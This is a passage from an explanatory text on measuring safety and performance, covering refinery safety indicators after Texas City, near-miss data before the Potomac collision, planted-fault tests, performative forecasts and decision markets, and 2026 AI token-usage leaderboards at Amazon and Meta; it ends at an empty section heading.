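Lind's report is possible because an ordinary plant has ten breakdowns a year. If boilers explode only once in fifty years, an evaluator has almost nothing to count. The evaluator can still check whether the safeguards are in working order, record how often an explosion nearly happened, or plant a harmless fault and see whether anyone finds it. These substitutes give results within months, but all of them can mislead, especially when somebody's bonus depends on them.

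### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed and escaped through an old vent stack, and the vapour exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

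The US Chemical Safety Board spent two years investigating the refinery explosion. According to its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), managers told a visiting executive in July 2004 that the injury rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might also be the best ever. Yet that same week, the refinery's own safety plan included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

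BP's injury rate was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, and most of these injuries come from simple accidents like falls. Handrails and gloves prevent many of them but don't stop a tower from overflowing. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other escapes of material at the refinery rose from 399 to 607 a year, and its equipment was out of service more of the time. Three people died there in 2004, but the injury rate counted a death the same as any other injury. Senior executives considered intervening but decided against it because the injury rate had improved, and BP raised the site's bonuses.

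BP then commissioned an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007) also warned in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* that time without a major accident can breed complacency. Five years after Texas City, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while working for BP. EHS Today reports that the CSB found the same focus on injury rates there.

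### Leading indicators

A better measure would have tracked the safeguards against explosions. Measures of this kind, such as the number of overdue inspections, are called leading indicators because they change before harm occurs. To choose them, an evaluator can list the steps by which an ordinary fault becomes a disaster, identify the safeguard that should stop the fault from progressing at each step, and measure how often that safeguard fails when tested.

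Suppose operators overfill a tower five times a year. The alarm fails to warn them 10% of the time, and an automatic cut-out fails to stop the pump 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, the expected number of overflows is:

5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years

If upkeep slips until the alarm fails half the time and the cut-out 10% of the time, this becomes:

5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 a year, or one every four years

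The risk is now 50 times higher, but the plant still has nearly an even chance of going three years without an overflow. Tests would reveal the change much sooner. If the site has 20 such alarms and staff test them all, about ten should fail instead of two.

The multiplication understates the risk if one lapse can disable both safeguards. At Texas City, the gauge and the alarm failed on the same day, and managers already knew the gauge was faulty. An evaluator should therefore ask what the safeguards have in common, such as a power supply or a maintenance crew. The main weakness of leading indicators is that they cover only the dangers somebody thought to list, so a plant can have perfect figures while the equipment that matters goes unmeasured.

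Measures of safety work can also become distorted targets. The Texas City refinery tracked the share of process-safety tasks, such as repairs recommended by auditors, that staff had marked as closed. The target was 90%, but the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety said the share had fallen since the refinery removed it from its bonus formula in 2003.

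Restoring the bonus might have produced more ticked boxes without more repairs. The CSB also found a habit of ticking boxes at the refinery. Staff had checked off steps in the start-up procedure that they had not completed, and had marked an outdated version of the procedure as current. Even honest staff can meet a 90% target by doing the easy work. If a list has 90 quick fixes and ten major repairs, they can close all the quick fixes and leave every serious hazard in place. It is safer to report the age of the oldest serious item as well, and to have an engineer reinspect a random sample of the closed items.

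### The industry's four tiers

After the explosion, the CSB recommended that the industry develop common indicators. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, definitions published in 2007 became the basis of a 2010 standard from the American Petroleum Institute (API). A later edition, API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2016), has four tiers.

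| Tier | What it covers | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with more serious consequences | Public |
| 2 | Releases with less serious consequences | Public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve having to open | The company |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management, such as overdue inspections | The company |

The fourth edition came out in August 2026. API (2026) explains that tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use because they are unique to each facility. This is reasonable, since a site with a short inspection list can easily have fewer overdue inspections than one with a thorough list. Keeping them internal also makes them less likely to become targets in a league table. But neighbours and investors then see only releases that have already happened. Trade unions, whose members would be closest to any explosion, withdrew from the drafting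 committee in 2009, according to slides from API.

The new edition also raises the damage-cost thresholds for tier 1 and tier 2 events to account for inflation, so that small fires do not count merely because repairs have become more expensive. The count may fall in the first year under the new thresholds even if nothing has become safer, so a company should use them to rescore its earlier events before claiming an improvement.

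By April 2025 the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* quotes the board as listing safety indicators among the significant advances since the explosion. This is good evidence that the industry adopted the indicators, but not that they have prevented explosions.

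### Near misses over the Potomac

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can reveal a danger sooner if someone collects and examines them.

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines passenger jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then looked for earlier signs of danger. Its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes many sources of data, including those below. Except for the Army's, the figures are for encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport.

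| Source | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and a federal data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the programme |
| Confidential reports to NASA | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | The public |
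| Radar system for finding risky encounters | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA and the programme |
| Radar system for tracking flight paths | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA |
| Army near-miss reports | None near the airport | The Army |

The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of this, but did not recognise the risk of a collision. It used the flight-path system mainly to study efficiency, and nobody had used it to track close encounters near the airport. The other radar system automatically flagged 874 encounters in the area for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. The NTSB found that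 the reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. In March 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the FAA could have used the data "any time", as FlightGlobal reports.

Other organisations had less information. PSA saw its own pilots' reports and some collision warnings, but not the radar data. The Army did not request FAA data or collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

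One available indicator was reassuring, but it missed conflicts in the last part of the approach, where the collision happened. Airliners carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Near Reagan it gave 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the system does not give these orders to landing aircraft below 900 feet, partly to avoid false alarms.

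The 15,214 encounters are easy to overinterpret in hindsight. Controllers may let aircraft pass close together when a pilot can see the other aircraft, and the radar data don't show when this happened. Only 210 of the encounters were within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically. There was also no standard definition of a close encounter, so nobody could say whether the total was high for a busy airport. Price (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the early and later estimates conflicted.

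However, the evidence of danger did not depend on the total. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The geometry of the route also showed the danger, because a helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the permitted 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to the runway the jet was using. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell the operators involved.

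### Why near misses reassure people

Near misses do not always make people more careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked participants to rate the manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, others that it had failed, and others that it had escaped failure only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in each case, but participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and much higher than the one whose mission failed.

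In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm. Those who knew that earlier drives through such storms had caused no damage were more willing to drive on, even though everyone had the same information about the odds of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made the same odds feel less dangerous.

When the odds of damage are unknown, it is reasonable to be slightly reassured by a safe drive. If the chance of damage might be either 5% or 20%, one safe drive is 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.2 times as likely under the lower figure. This assumes that engineers learn only that the rover survived. If they also find that a wheel almost came off, the drive is evidence of danger.

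Texas City is a real example of people getting used to danger. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of start-ups. Operators did not report it, and managers did not check the computer records. Because none of these start-ups had ended in an explosion, people had come to treat an overfilled tower as normal.

Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss stressed how nearly the harm had happened. A useful report therefore includes what prevented the accident. "The pilot turned 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter" is better than "no loss of separation", and also lets the reader ask whether the same action would work next time.

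### When a low count earns a reward

A company that rewards managers for having few near misses will probably get fewer reports. Suppose two plants each have 50 near misses a year. Staff at the first report 80% of them and staff at the second report 10%, so head office sees 40 from the first and five from the second. On a league table, the second plant looks eight times safer, although its managers are learning much less about its hazards. The Texas City safety plan listed this as a key risk: staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

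Paying for each report would cause the opposite problem, as staff would file reports about loose handrails and wet floors. Head office should therefore set no target for the number of reports. It can judge managers on what they did about a random sample of reports, and protect the people who file them. NASA runs the confidential system in the table so that the FAA, which enforces the rules, doesn't learn who made a report.

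An automatic record can show how much goes unreported. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near Reagan National Airport, while radar recorded an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, or about 67 a year. The two figures cover different periods and routes, and some pilots may have had the helicopter in sight and seen nothing to report. But the gap is large enough to justify checking the radar data before concluding that close calls are rare.

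Automatic counts can be distorted too. If operators lose money for every pass within 500 feet, some may aim for 510. The company should publish the full distribution of distances and look for bunching just outside the limit, as with ambulance response times.

### Planting faults and fake threats

An organisation can test whether a safeguard would catch a real threat by planting a harmless imitation. This tests the safeguard more directly than indicators or near misses do. Airports use software that inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags, then tells the screener it was a test. Software companies can add deliberate faults to a program before a review, and AI developers test their monitoring systems in a similar way.

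The procedure has five steps.

1. Decide which threats the safeguard should catch, and have someone outside the team design imitations of them.
2. Mix them into ordinary work at random times, keeping a secret list.
3. Count how many the team catches, and how many harmless items it wrongly flags.
4. Calculate the range that chance allows.
5. Remove every planted item, and study the ones that the team missed.

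If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults, the catch rate is 80%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. If they had caught all 50, the rule of three would still allow a miss rate of up to about 6%.

The result also gives an estimate of how many real faults remain. If the same reviewers found 60 real faults, and real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the program had about 60/0.8 = 75 real faults, so about 15 remain. Using the ends of the interval instead of 80% puts the number remaining between about 7 and 30.

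Real faults are often harder to find than planted ones, because earlier checks have already removed the easy ones. Suppose half the 50 planted faults were easy and half were hard, and the reviewers caught all 25 easy ones but only 15 of the hard ones, or 80% overall. If the program itself had five easy faults and 50 hard ones before the review, they would catch 5 + 30 = 35 of the 55, or 64%. Test designers also plant faults they can imagine, whereas a smuggler looks for a method nobody has imagined.

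Tests may also cover only part of the safeguard. A fake image tests whether a screener can read an X-ray, but not whether a passenger could carry a weapon through the body scanner. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Undercover tests are too expensive to run every hour, so an airport needs both kinds.

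Testing can also change how well people work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Frequent fake threats may therefore make screeners better at spotting real ones. But if an airport plants fakes only during one test week, screeners will probably catch a larger share of threats that week than during the rest of the year.

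A catch rate still doesn't measure averted harm, which also depends on how many people try to bring a bomb. Screeners who catch 80% of bombs avert a great deal of harm if ten people a year try to bring one. If nobody tries, the screeners avert no harm directly, although the checkpoint may be deterring attempts.

Planted tests are easy to distort once they carry a reward. Suppose two screeners each see 50 fake threats and 1,000 harmless bags. The first catches 40 threats and stops 20 harmless bags, while the second catches 45 threats and stops 300 harmless bags. If the bonus depends only on catches, the second screener gets it, and soon everyone will stop more harmless bags. Screeners may also learn to recognise a small library of test images, and programmers can look through a program's edit history for the planted faults. The people who design the tests therefore need to keep adding new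 tests, and should not report to the manager whose team they are testing.

### What two reviewers miss

Two reviewers working separately can provide a similar estimate without planting anything. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, and ten of these are the same. The second reviewer found ten of the first one's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If 15 faults are half of the total, there are about 30:

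total = 20 × 15/10 = 30

Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and anything from none to about 11 unseen faults would be unsurprising. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that a fault found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is usually false, because some faults are easier to see than others. Suppose a program has 20 easy faults, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 18 faults, 13 of which the other also finds. The formula gives 18 × 18/13 ≈ 25 faults in total. The reviewers have found 23, so they would conclude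 that about two are left, when there are 17. If one reviewer specialises in security and the other in calculations, they will find few of the same faults, and the estimate will be too high.

The estimate is also easy to game. If the two reviewers above compare notes and both submit all 25 faults, the formula gives 25 × 25/25 = 25, which implies that they missed none. A manager who needs a low figure to release the product on time can get one by letting the reviewers confer before they submit their lists. Someone other than the manager should therefore collect both lists before the reviewers talk.

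## Scoring warnings and forecasts that change what happens

A fault planted in a program stays there whatever the reviewers expect to find. A warning is harder to test, because people who believe it may prevent the event it predicts. The evaluator then sees that the predicted trouble didn't occur, which would also be true if the forecast had been mistaken.

### Why a heeded warning scores badly

A common way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score. For one event, it is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

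Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster at Lind's plant says a compressor has an 80% chance of failing this month. The crew replaces a worn part, which cuts the risk to 10%, and the compressor keeps running. The forecaster scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, while a colleague who said 10% scores 0.01, and lower is better. If head office ranks forecasters by this score, it will keep the colleague, even though the compressor would probably have failed if the crew had relied on the colleague's forecast.

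More data would not help, because over many such repairs a forecaster who always says 80% has an average Brier score of 0.58, while one who always says 10% averages 0.09 (lower is better). If the crew had ignored the warnings, the averages would have been 0.16 and 0.65 respectively.

Scoring can also distort what forecasters say. Forecasters normally get their best average Brier score by reporting what they believe, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this generally fails when the forecast influences the event. Suppose the crew repairs the compressor whenever the forecast is above 50%. The true risk is then 10% after any forecast above 50% and 80% after any other, so no forecast can match it. The forecaster gets the best average score by saying 50% or very slightly more, even though they wouldn't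 believe that figure in either case. That score is 0.25 whether or not the crew acts, so the forecaster gains nothing by getting the compressor repaired.

### Two forecasts instead of one

The remedy is to ask for two forecasts, the risk if the crew repairs the compressor and the risk if it doesn't. Forecasts of 10% and 80% can then both be correct. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that a correct forecast of this kind exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. If the warning also makes operators run the compressor more gently, the forecaster has to allow for that too.

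However, an evaluator can score only the forecast for the action that the crew took. After a repair, the 10% forecast scores 0.01 and the 80% forecast gets no score. A forecaster who had said 99% instead of 80% would get the same score, so someone who wants a bigger maintenance budget can exaggerate the danger of doing nothing without being caught.

Physical evidence can sometimes show what would have happened without the warning. The crew can run the old part on a test rig, or ask an engineer who hasn't seen the forecast whether it would have lasted the month. Forecasters can also predict only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention COVID-19 forecasters who did this so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the result.

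### Finding out what would have happened

If failures are cheap and endanger nobody, the company can test the forecasts by ignoring a few warnings at random. Suppose it receives 400 warnings, each giving a machine an 80% chance of failing, and randomly chooses 20 of the machines to leave alone. If 16 of them fail, the forecasts look about right, although a sample this small is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

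Hospitals face the same problem with software that warns doctors about patients at risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated doctors acting on a published model's alerts. The more often they acted and the better the treatment worked, the less accurate the model appeared, although its predictions had not changed. Withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would reveal the true accuracy, but this is hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts.

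Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back. Suppose a model issues alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Ten of the 100 deteriorate, as do 20 of the other 900. The model seems to be right in 10% of its alerts and to catch a third of the cases. But if the alerts led doctors to treat 60 more patients, and treatment lowers the risk for such patients by 50 percentage points, the alerts prevented 30 cases. With those cases added back, the model was right in 40 of its 100 alerts and caught 40 of 60 cases.

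The method worked well in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get because doctors tend to treat the patients who are already most ill.

Comparing similar units can also show how much a repair helps. If a crew repairs every machine with a risk score above 50, machines that score 49 and 51 are nearly alike except for the repair. If 30% of the machines that score 49 fail and 5% of those that score 51 do, the repair lowers the risk of failure by about 25 percentage points. This comparison is free, but the company learns little from it about machines that score 90.

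### Markets on decisions

Some economists and technologists want organisations to choose between options by letting people bet on the results. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an option succeeds, and the organisation picks the option whose contracts have the highest price. Everyone who bet on a rejected option gets their money back, so forecasts about rejected options go unscored here too.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises Othman and Sandholm's finding that, in some markets used to choose between options, a fully informed trader can profit by getting a worse option chosen. Suppose option A has an 80% chance of success and trades at 80 cents, while option B has a 60% chance but trades at 50 cents. A trader who knows these chances expects no profit if the company picks A, so the trader buys B and sells A until A's price falls below B's. If nobody corrects the price in time, the company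 picks B, the trader makes about 10 cents on average on each B contract bought at 50 cents, and the sales of A are cancelled.

Prices can mislead even when traders bet what they believe. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out that people with high vitamin D die less often mainly because they are richer, thinner and healthier, so a bet on their survival should cost more even if the vitamin does nothing. Similarly, if head office orders special inspections only after hearing bad news, traders will expect more explosions at plants that get one, even though cancelling the inspections would not make those plants safer.

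Random choice solves both problems but has drawbacks. A company could roll a 20-sided die, refund every bet if it lands on 1 to 19, and pick an option at random if it lands on 20. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a post defending these markets, objects that this works only for people who agree to it, so nobody could use it to learn what would happen if Apple sued them. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) adds that the company must sometimes take an option it believes is worse. Choosing at random less often makes the rewards more erratic, because if only 5% of bets count, each has to pay 20 times as much. The paper proposes scoring forecasters against a separate signal that is related to the outcome but doesn't depend on the decision, much like the one the test rig provides for the compressor.

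### When a warning is worth acting on

A forecast is useful if it leads to better decisions, and the cost–loss rule shows when acting on one pays. If acting costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p, acting is worthwhile when:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If acting costs $1 million and prevents a $20 million loss, the company should act whenever the risk is above 1/20 = 5%. If acting prevents only half the loss, the threshold is 10%.

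Near the 5% threshold, no harm will follow about 19 warnings in 20, even if nobody acts. A manager who treats these warnings as errors will act too rarely. Suppose a company receives 130 accurate forecasts over ten years, of which 100 give a 6% chance of harm, 20 give a 30% chance and 10 give an 80% chance. The costs are as above. A warning counts as a false alarm here if no harm would have followed even without action.

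| Company acts on forecasts of | Warnings acted on | Losses prevented | False alarms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% or more | 130 | 20 | 85% | $270 million |
| 30% or more | 30 | 14 | 53% | $250 million |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 20% | $150 million |

A target of at most 20% false alarms would cost the company $120 million and discourage forecasters from warning about moderate risks.

### False alarms and tornadoes

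The table assumes that people respond to the hundredth warning as they did to the first. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tests this assumption using American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for other influences on casualties, it finds that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. The effect was large, and it held for several ways of defining the area and the period.

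Tornadoes suit this kind of study because taking shelter protects people without stopping the storm. An evaluator can therefore tell whether a warning was false even if everyone heeded it, which is impossible in the compressor example.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false in 2011, and that the meteorologist James Spann had no doubt the false alarms led to deaths. But the evidence on how people respond is mixed. Surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States found that the share of warnings people thought were false alarms was unrelated to the actual share in their county. This makes it less clear that residents were tracking false alarms and losing trust in warnings, though it doesn't refute the casualty figures.

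The cost–loss rule can include lost trust as a cost. If each false alarm does $t million of later harm because fewer people respond, the threshold becomes:

p > (C + t)/(L + t)

With t = 0.2, the threshold rises from 5% to 5.9%. With t = 1, it rises to 9.5%, and the company should stop acting on forecasts of 6%. Even then, about nine in ten warnings near the threshold would be false alarms. The tornado evidence is therefore a reason to warn somewhat less often, but it does not justify aiming for a low false-alarm rate.

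According to Trainor and colleagues (2015), the US National Weather Service tracks false alarms, missed tornadoes, the share of tornadoes detected and how much notice its warnings give. Evaluators have to read these figures together, because a forecaster can eliminate false alarms by never issuing a warning. Publishing the probability of a tornado would also help people decide when to act, since a hospital that needs an hour to move its patients should act at a lower probability than a family with a cellar.

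### Predictions that alter their own outcomes

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" for the general problem of predictions that change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which developers fit a model to data and the model's use then changes the data. The survey distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, since a prediction can change behaviour even when nobody is chasing a target, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers down another road.

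The cycle is a hazard for any company that updates its model from its own records. Suppose a crew gives more attention to machines with higher forecasts, so that:

share that fail = 0.8 − 0.7 × forecast

The first model predicts that 80% will fail, so the crew works hard and 24% fail. The company refits the model to that record and it predicts 24%, so the crew relaxes and 63% fail. The next forecasts are 63%, 36% and 55%, and they eventually settle at about 47%, where the forecast matches the result.

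The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such feedback invalidates economic forecasts. Three later scholars showed in reply that a forecast can equal the outcome it causes if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, as the review *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. The 47% forecast does equal the outcome it causes, but it is a poor result for the company, since an inaccurate forecast of 100% would have cut failures to 10%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) similarly concludes that accurate prediction is always possible by a modern statistical definition, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

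In medicine, a model can even look better because it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

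To put numbers on this, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and the hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Slow-growing, alive at six months | Fast-growing, alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates patients, is here the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises because 20 more patients have died, all of whom the model had ranked low.

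A helpful model can also score worse once it is in use. If a hospital that treated nobody starts giving an effective drug to patients the model rates as high-risk, fewer of them fall ill, the model's AUC drops, and managers may scrap a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which changes in AUC indicate harm, but only for a simple case with two groups of patients who were all previously treated under the same policy.

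In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 40 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 did, so checking its calibration (whether predicted risks match actual ones) would reveal that something had changed. But a helpful model also loses its calibration, because it changes outcomes too. The paper proves that a model that stays calibrated after doctors start using it has either changed no treatments or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. Hospitals therefore need to measure patients' outcomes. An earlier version of the paper (2023) recommends giving the model to randomly selected doctors and comparing their patients with other doctors' patients.

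### The 2026 dispute over funding forecasting

In April 2026 a former top-ranked player on the forecasting site Manifold published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The post was aimed at effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. It estimated that the movement's funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argued that nobody could point to demonstrably better decisions as a result. It said the lack of results is easy to overlook because forecasting is fun and feels productive.

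The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and has received large grants, replied in the comments that much of the institute's influence was confidential. It had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials. In one public example, the institute's forecasters had predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, which helped persuade the funder Coefficient Giving to pay for better ones. The head conceded that the institute's impact had fallen far short of their hopes, but said that the fair comparison was with think tanks, whose effects are equally hard to trace.

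*Forecasting is not overrated*, another response, put the main funder's spending at about $50 million over almost a decade. It compared forecasting sites to Wikipedia, a public resource that many people use without contributing. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March, before the argument began. The closure is weak evidence for the critics, because Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds.

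One user did describe using betting markets on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating a conference venue and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep there. The critic found this interesting but was not persuaded. The example is evidence that a forecast shaped a plan, though nobody can yet say whether it made the plan better.

The critics are right that the public evidence is thin. Citations and meetings with officials show that people noticed a forecast, but not that it led them to make better decisions. Confidential work could still be valuable, and an independent assessor with access to it could check whether it is, as the oversight board did with the NSA's 54 cases.

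Under the cost–loss rule with a threshold of 5%, correcting a forecast from 63% to 65% does not change the decision. Correcting it from 4% to 6% does, but gains only 0.06 × 20 − 1 = $0.2 million on average, while correcting it from 2% to 30% gains $5 million. Better accuracy scores are therefore a poor guide to value unless someone also records which decisions changed.

A funder could collect the evidence in four steps.

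1. Ask decision-makers to write down their choice, and their own estimate of the risk, before they see a forecast.
2. Show them the forecast and record what they change. If forecasts for 200 grants cost $100,000 and change ten of them, each change has to be worth $10,000 on average.
3. Provide forecasts for a random half of similar decisions, and compare the results as well as the choices. An economist in the discussion was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions.
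4. Check whether a cheaper source, such as a colleague's guess, would have led to the same change.

The third step matters because good predictions often fail to improve results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which caseworkers received computer recommendations on which programme would best help each jobseeker, and largely ignored them. A system that warned Wisconsin schools about students likely to drop out seems to have had little or no effect. But in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Those students also got extra advice, however, so the trial can't show how much the predictions added. To find out, a university would have to give all the students the same amount of advice and use predictions to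 direct it for only half of them.

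## Deciding what to spend on AI systems

A university that buys a prediction system can count how many of its students graduate. Companies that gave their staff AI tools in 2026 often counted how much the staff used them, which is a much less direct measure of success.

### From usage to results

Suppose Lind's company pays £60,000 a year for an AI system that drafts inspection sheets for maintenance crews. The company could judge the system at any of four points between an engineer's request and a customer's delivery.

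| Link | What the company records | Cost of each | What the figure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3,000 requests to the system | £20 | Whether anything useful came of them |
| Output | 600 sheets drafted | £100 | Errors, padding, and sheets that nobody needed |
| Checked output | 400 sheets that an engineer approved | £150 | The engineer's time, and errors the engineer overlooked |
| Result for the customer | 50 fewer hours of late deliveries | £1,200 | Later benefits, and whatever else changed that year |

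The company can tell whether the system is worth its price only from the last row. For the same number of requests, the system saves £100,000 and pays for itself if an hour's delay costs the company £2,000. If an hour's delay costs £500, the system saves £25,000 and the company should cancel it.

But filling in the last row takes a year and requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, for example by looking at similar plants without the system. Usage is very easy to record because it is on the supplier's bill.

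### The leaderboards of 2026

Suppliers usually measure use in tokens, the small chunks of text that an AI model reads and writes. A token is about four characters, according to DT Next. Token counts predict bills well, but in 2026 some technology companies also used them to rank staff.

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began showing token counts on internal leaderboards, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Staff could also use an in-house tool, MeshClaw, to set up agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Employees said colleagues were using MeshClaw for needless work to raise their token counts.

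Amazon had told staff that the counts would play no part in performance evaluations, but several employees believed their managers were watching them anyway. One employee told 404 Media they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. The Financial Times describes strong pressure to use the tools, but it does not report that anyone lost their job over a low count.

Amazon closed one of the leaderboards, KiroRank, in late May. Amazon said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but employees suspected it was closed because of cheating and wasted money. A spokesperson called KiroRank an informal tracker built by a group of employees, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). HR Brew reports that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI".

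An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by how many tokens they used. It was called "Claudeonomics", after the AI model Claude, and heavy users earned titles such as "Token Legend". According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some left agents running for hours to raise their totals. That is about 700 million tokens per employee over the 30 days, or more than 90 million characters a day. Nobody could read that much, so the figure mostly reflects what machines processed on their own.

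The ranking disappeared two days after the press reported it. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee had taken it down without being asked. Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers, and had told staff the year before that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

A company that rewards token use also has to pay for every token, a flaw that the rat-tail bounty in Hanoi did not have. At $1 per million, 60 trillion tokens would cost $60 million. A token ranking therefore orders engineers by how much they spent, so one who solves a problem with one short question will rank below a colleague who leaves an agent running all night.

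Amazon has reportedly turned to a measure called "normalised deployments" (LatestLY, *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down*). A deployment puts a software change into use, so this measures output. It is closer to the goal than a token count, but developers may be able to raise it by splitting one change into several.

### The case for counting use

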